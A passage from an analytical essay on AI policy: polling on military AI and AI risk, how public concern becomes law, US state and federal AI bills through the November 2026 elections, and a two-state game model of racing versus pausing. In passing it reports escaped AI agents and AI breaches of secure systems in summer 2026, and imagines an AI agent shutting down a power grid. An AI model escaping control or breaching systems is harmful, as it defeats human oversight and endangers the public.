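In most of this research, people who think a technology is dangerous want less of it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, expected to find the same for military AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for their study in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey covered six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved killing and how much a human controlled them.

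People were less willing to support military AI when its use was lethal and when the machine decided more for itself. AI that kills without human control had the least support in all nine countries. People who thought AI was beneficial in general were much more supportive of military AI, and this belief was the strongest predictor of support. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. Moral opposition to letting machines decide whom to kill predicted lower support mainly for AI that kills without human control.

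People who thought AI risky were more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction before they collected the data. They suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own side can't do without. This reasoning is familiar from nuclear weapons, and it would also explain why Americans who worry about AI want to develop it faster than China.

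The link between perceived risk and support could also have simpler explanations. Some people give high ratings to everything on a survey, which would create a positive link even if the two were unrelated. Lundgren and Tallberg suspected a similar habit when Chinese participants rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere did. People who think AI is powerful may also consider it both dangerous and useful to an army, without thinking about what the enemy is doing. A survey that records opinions only once can't easily separate these possibilities.

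The finding is hard to reconcile with the affect heuristic, which implies that people who dislike a technology will see more risk in it and support it less. It doesn't conflict with the seven-country experiment, however, because respondents there were asked what rules they wanted, while respondents in this study were asked what armies should be able to do. Someone frightened of military AI may want strict rules for everyone and good weapons for their own country until those rules exist. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for international regulation was stronger for warfare than for work or policing.

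### Wording and weak opinions

Small changes in the wording of a poll question can change the answers a great deal. In 1940 an American pollster asked some people whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54% said yes. He asked others whether it should allow them, and 75% said no. Both answers support the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow." A proposal to "ban" a kind of research might therefore get less support in polls than a proposal "not to allow" it.

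According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The question gave people little reason to choose speed, because the alternative was to go fast and make mistakes. The result might have been different if the question had offered patients an earlier cure.

Public support for safety over innovation depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In the May Fox News poll, 81% of those who chose a side put protecting the public first. In Rutgers's August poll, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation, so strict regulation had the support of 70% of those who took a side. In the seven-country experiment, where the proposals also differed in other ways, safety won about 61% of the time. Few people will vote against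 "protecting the public", but wording doesn't explain the whole difference because the samples differ too.

Poll answers about catastrophe are especially sensitive to wording. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In October 2026, only 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap probably reflects the questions rather than a calmer public, since the first question was about what could happen and the second about what was likely. In the later poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, a danger that the summer's incidents had made easy to imagine.

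Many people have no firm opinion, and a poll's design can hide this. Researchers in Cincinnati once asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Some questions about AI are hard. When Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults what effect AI would have on various things over ten years, 26% were not sure about household utility costs. In Pew's poll about the pace of AI, 16% chose "not sure", an option AP-NORC's poll didn't offer. About as many people said "too fast" in Pew's poll as in AP-NORC's, but fewer said "about right" or "too slow". So when a poll doesn't offer "not sure", undecided people may be more likely to make AI's pace look acceptable than to inflate the demand for slowing it.

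The seven-country experiment asked participants about work, policing and war in a random order, which makes it a good test of how firm their views were. Their preference for safety didn't depend on the order. But compared with the first set of questions, their preference for government control was about four points stronger in the second set and three points stronger in the third. Since the average preference was only about three points, people must have begun with almost none. They seem to have formed an opinion about who should write the rules during the survey.

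General concern about AI has been steadier. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the next summer, and has been between 50% and 52% in every reading since, including June 2026. Other measures have changed more. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become more negative after two years of improving, with the biggest change among young adults. Pew's question compares concern with excitement, so it can miss changes in how strongly people feel. Rutgers found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

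People can hold a steady opinion that matters little to them. In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In September, AI came last among the 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation.

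## How public concern becomes law, or fails to

Voters can worry about a danger for years without getting a law against it. Usually an event has to draw attention to the danger, the issue has to matter enough at elections that politicians are afraid to ignore it, and someone has to have a proposal ready. Opponents then organise, and officials decide whether to act. The process can fail at any of these steps, or it can produce a law aimed at the wrong danger.

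### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that worse may follow. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, which makes it hard for an industry to settle the matter quietly. In March 1989, for example, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 40 million litres of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued about oil spill legislation for some 14 years, and it passed a law in August 1990.

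An event is most likely to turn public concern into law when somebody has already worked out what to do. Birkland found that earthquakes prompted more serious discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised and had proposals to offer.

Research accidents can be poor focusing events, because people may disagree for years about whether one happened. COVID-19 got everyone's attention, but people who blame a laboratory for it want different laws from people who blame a market.

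The AI breaches of summer 2026 were easier to interpret because the companies admitted them. In September, ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents when they asked their leaders to speed up pending bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By early December, none of those bills had become law. Garekar (2026) had judged major legislation unlikely before major incidents in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, which implies that the breach of Hugging Face wasn't big enough. But the oil spill law took 17 months, and at that pace a law prompted by the breach would pass in December 2027.

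### Availability cascades

People tend to think a danger is more likely when they can easily recall an example of it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued that this tendency can reinforce itself. News about a danger makes people worry, worried people talk about it, and their talk supplies more examples and more news. Some people come to believe in the danger because others seem to, and some who doubt it stay quiet because they don't want to look heartless or foolish.

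A calculation shows how a group of sensible people can go wrong like this. Suppose a technology is safe, and each person who looks into it has a two-in-three chance of getting the right impression. People announce their views one after another, treat earlier announcements as evidence, and follow their own impression when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two call the technology dangerous, the third should agree even if it seems safe to her, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A large group will settle on the wrong answer about 20% of the time. If 25 people instead made up their minds separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong about 4% of the time.

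One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls next to a buried chemical dump. Alarm about it in 1978 helped bring about the federal Superfund law on toxic waste two years later, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak. They wanted expert bodies to have more say in such decisions, so that officials could resist a sudden panic.

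Kuran and Sunstein chose cases where they thought the public had overreacted, so their examples can't show how often cascades mislead people. A cascade can also spread a justified fear, or unjustified calm if the first people to speak are dismissive. It is often hard to tell at the time whether a cascade is misleading people. In November 2026, a series of outages affected email, air travel and banking. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the outages increased concern about AI, although the Trump administration insisted they weren't linked.

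### Cambridge, 1976–77

A panel that hears both sides before a council votes is one protection against a cascade. In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory to do moderately risky recombinant DNA work. Vellucci had enjoyed quarrelling with Harvard in public for years, but some of Harvard's own biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, also opposed the laboratory. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to the two riskiest classes of experiment, and it later extended the halt.

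The council also appointed a panel of residents who did no such research, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a doctor and a nun who worked in a hospital. The panel heard scientists on both sides for about four months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the work under the federal guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council passed an ordinance along these lines in February. It banned the riskiest class of experiment and set up a local committee to oversee the rest.

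The city council's ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money. Congress left such companies uncovered. Its members introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, but biologists lobbied hard against them, new evidence suggested that the danger was small, and none passed.

Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge. Clear local rules may have helped, though Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were probably a much bigger attraction. The panel turned a dispute that had begun partly as a feud into a rule that most scientists could accept. It succeeded by letting safe work continue, so nobody knows whether such a panel would have recognised a dangerous experiment.

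### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles high in the atmosphere. Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release less than two kilograms of material, probably powdered calcium carbonate, so that instruments could measure how it behaved.

In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and several environmental groups objected. They complained nobody had consulted them and feared the research would lead to large-scale use and give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

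The campaigners stopped SCoPEx without a law, by persuading the company that controlled the launch site. The dispute was about what the experiment might lead to, since nobody seriously thought that two kilograms of chalk would harm the climate. This kind of objection is hard to answer with data, because a successful experiment would have made the critics more worried.

Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Many supporters of the bans believed that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that the government is secretly spraying. The trails are mostly ice, formed when water vapour from the engines freezes. In a 2016 survey of 77 specialists in atmospheric chemistry and pollution, 76 said they had seen no evidence of a secret spraying programme. But Tennessee's legislators opened their law with the claim that the federal government may be conducting geoengineering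 experiments. In Florida, releasing substances to change the weather, temperature or sunlight is now a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and airports must report aircraft that carry equipment for it.

Some supporters had a better reason, which was that a start-up called Make Sunsets had begun releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in 2022 and selling credits for the cooling. But the greatest danger of solar geoengineering is probably that one country starts doing it on a large scale without the consent of others, and a state ban on releases over Florida would not prevent that. The ban also covers cloud seeding, a much older way of trying to make rain. Neither legislature had a body like the Cambridge panel to separate the real danger from the imaginary one.

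### The California bills

California's bill SB 1047 was drafted before any focusing event. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

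Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts, who emphasised transparency in their June 2025 report. Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The new bill dropped the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes but kept published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the earlier bill, endorsed SB 53.

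A law can pass without a disaster if its sponsor keeps trying and gives up the parts that opponents dislike most. The concessions between SB 1047 and SB 53 were large. SB 1047 would have let California sue over a catastrophe, while SB 53 mainly helps the state learn of one in advance.

### Washington against the states

In 2025 Congress nearly cancelled state laws of this kind when Republicans put a ten-year block on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Child-safety groups, state attorneys general, musicians worried about voice imitation and conservatives who wanted states to govern themselves all opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block.

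Donald Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws. But even a legally weak order can discourage states. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

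Connecticut was less cautious, and its governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. It estimates that a single federal rulebook would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate is only as reliable as the industry's own forecast.

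By June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require audits and incident reports from developers of the largest models, and stop states from adding their own requirements on those subjects. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would go well beyond anything in SB 53.

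The argument is now about what the states would lose in return. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a conference in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The head of the trade group replied that companies needed consistent rules in all 50 states. Trahan had already moved towards Fiefia's side with her November revision, which would replace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

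### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. Sanders's office cited the summer's breaches to justify the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

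The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem. Its criteria, according to Crowell & Moring, include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without permission. If meeting either one were enough, the definition would cover some models that companies had already built. The pause also has no end date, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by never getting the agency running, and one who liked AI could end it by approving weak rules.

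The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass what was then a Republican Congress. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled it, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He had already said that the only safeguard the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

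### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a state AI law, won seats in the House. Colorado had replaced Rutinel's law less than six months earlier.

These majorities are large, but not large enough to make law without Trump. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republican senators just to send him a bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, Giella reports. On 19 November he told an Asia-Pacific summit that the United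 States opposed any strict regulation of AI, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. His administration prefers the voluntary White House Accord, whose signatories have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

A more promising route is to attach a measure to a bill that Trump has to sign to keep the government or the army running. Congress may do this with limits on selling AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe how a November scandal over Nvidia's links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset gave new momentum to several existing bills. Members of both parties want to add them to the annual defence bill. This fits Birkland's account closely, since the event was sudden and embarrassing and the proposals were already written.

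It is less clear how much the election was about AI. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, although AI had come last among 13 issues in a September survey. The exit poll question mentioned AI by name and grouped it with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity prices, noise or land use. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes candidates in Texas and Ohio who used that anger to beat sitting Republicans, but also mentions a strong national swing that would have helped Democrats anyway.

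Campaign spending is not much better as evidence. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets money from Anthropic, spent over $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. Its rival Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its clearest success was in a New York primary, where it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat may have frightened other legislators more than one would expect from the totals.

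### Whether to join forces

People who fear losing control of AI disagree about whether to campaign with people who dislike it for other reasons, such as lost jobs, electricity bills or harm to children. The main argument for doing so is that few voters rank human extinction among their top concerns, so a campaign needs other supporters. The 99 to 1 vote in the Senate would have been impossible without people who cared about music, children or the rights of states. Many of these groups had no reason to agree about superintelligence, but they could still support the same outcome.

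The argument against relying on allies with other concerns is that they want rules against the danger they care about, and those rules may not slow dangerous research. Voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centres in November. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval procedures. It also cites a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia. If a local ban only moves a data centre to another country, the neighbours get what they wanted, but the company can still train the same model.

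Allies may also settle for measures that address only their own concerns. A fund to retrain workers might satisfy people worried about jobs, and a rule making data centres pay for their own electricity might satisfy people worried about bills, but neither would slow research. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protection for electricity customers, while the House was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act. People who object to AI in schools and offices may accept limits on its use and not care what companies build for themselves.

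Some supporters of a slowdown are wary of campaigning for it because they find it hard to work beside other campaigners without starting to repeat their arguments, including the bad ones. A campaigner who wins with a claim she doesn't believe may also lose the trust of the experts she needs later.

Allies with different concerns are less of a problem when they all want the same measure, as when people worried about fraud and people worried about extinction both find incident reports useful. It also helps if somebody checks the measure against the danger before it passes. Vellucci's grudge against Harvard did little harm in Cambridge because a panel reviewed the issue before the ordinance passed. Believers in secret spraying, by contrast, helped get their mistake written into law.

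### A model of two states

A national law could still fail if rival countries continue the research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that two rival states might each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. The paper has not yet passed peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited until it is safe.

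Each state in the model either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both states by C. A state that wins while pausing never loses control. Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on B = 0.15/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

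Let q be the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)q / 0.15 − 1

and does better to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)q / 0.15 − 1.

These values follow from the formulas for two evenly matched states, so that q is 0.5.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C above which a joint pause is stable | C above which each pauses regardless |
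|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state wants to do what the other does, as in the middle range of Grace's race game, so each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each will pause without any assurance that the other will.

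A large lead changes this. A state with an 88% chance of winning pauses once C is above about 1.4, whatever the other state does. The weaker state keeps trying to overtake the paused leader until C reaches about 3.6.

The results depend heavily on what pausing means. In the model, a state that pauses against an evenly matched racer still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and safely. That chance is its only reason to pause alone. If pausing meant stopping work, the state would lose any chance of winning and face the same 15% risk from its rival, so it would always do better to race. A joint halt could still hold if each state valued the resulting stalemate at 0.5 and neither could cheat undetected. Breaking the halt would then leave a state worse off on average when C was above about 2.3.

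Both states also have to believe the risk is 15%. If racing gave the same speed advantage but leaders thought the risk was 2%, C would have to exceed about 18 for a stable joint pause and about 84 for each state to pause whatever the other does. Leaders who resist a pause probably think extinction is unlikely, not that it would be a modest loss, and the model holds their estimate of the risk fixed.

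Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real states choose repeatedly, more than two might compete, and a president facing an election may not act in the country's long-term interest. They expect a moratorium to be harder with more competitors.

They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful. Their evidence includes the 2023 pause letter, opinion polls, Joe Biden's executive order on AI and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of what researchers and the public think, but they leave out Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025. His speeches since then suggest that the American government sees coming second as worse than losing control.

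### When alarm speeds up a race

Some people who want AI slowed fear that a moderately alarmed government would be worse than an indifferent one. An indifferent government may let ordinary complaints about jobs or children produce regulation that slows companies a little. A moderately alarmed one would conclude that superintelligence gives its owner decisive power, treat China as the threat and tell companies to hurry. Only a thoroughly alarmed government would see superintelligence itself as the threat and want everyone to stop.

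The two-state model can produce the same pattern, although Roussel and colleagues don't use it that way. Suppose evenly matched leaders put C at 1.0 and are quite unsure that anyone can build superintelligence, so σ is 0.2. A joint pause is stable. A frightening demonstration then persuades them that losing control would be worse than they had thought, and C rises to 1.4. But it also persuades them that superintelligence is possible, so σ falls to 0.1 and the value of C needed for a stable joint pause rises to 1.6. They now race, even though they are more frightened than before. If C rose to 3, a joint pause would be stable again.

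The response to an accident therefore depends largely on whom officials blame. If an AI agent shuts down a power grid, people may want such agents stopped, or they may want better ones to defend the grid against foreign attackers. The Nvidia scandal led members of Congress towards keeping chips from China, and Jay Clayton, who leads the federal AI task force, says that not being first is itself a serious risk. Campaigners who want a different response would need to explain the danger and write their proposal before an accident happens.

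But governments preoccupied with national security have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, because each feared that the other would respond to better defences by building more missiles. Each could use satellites to check that the other was complying. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against missiles from other countries.
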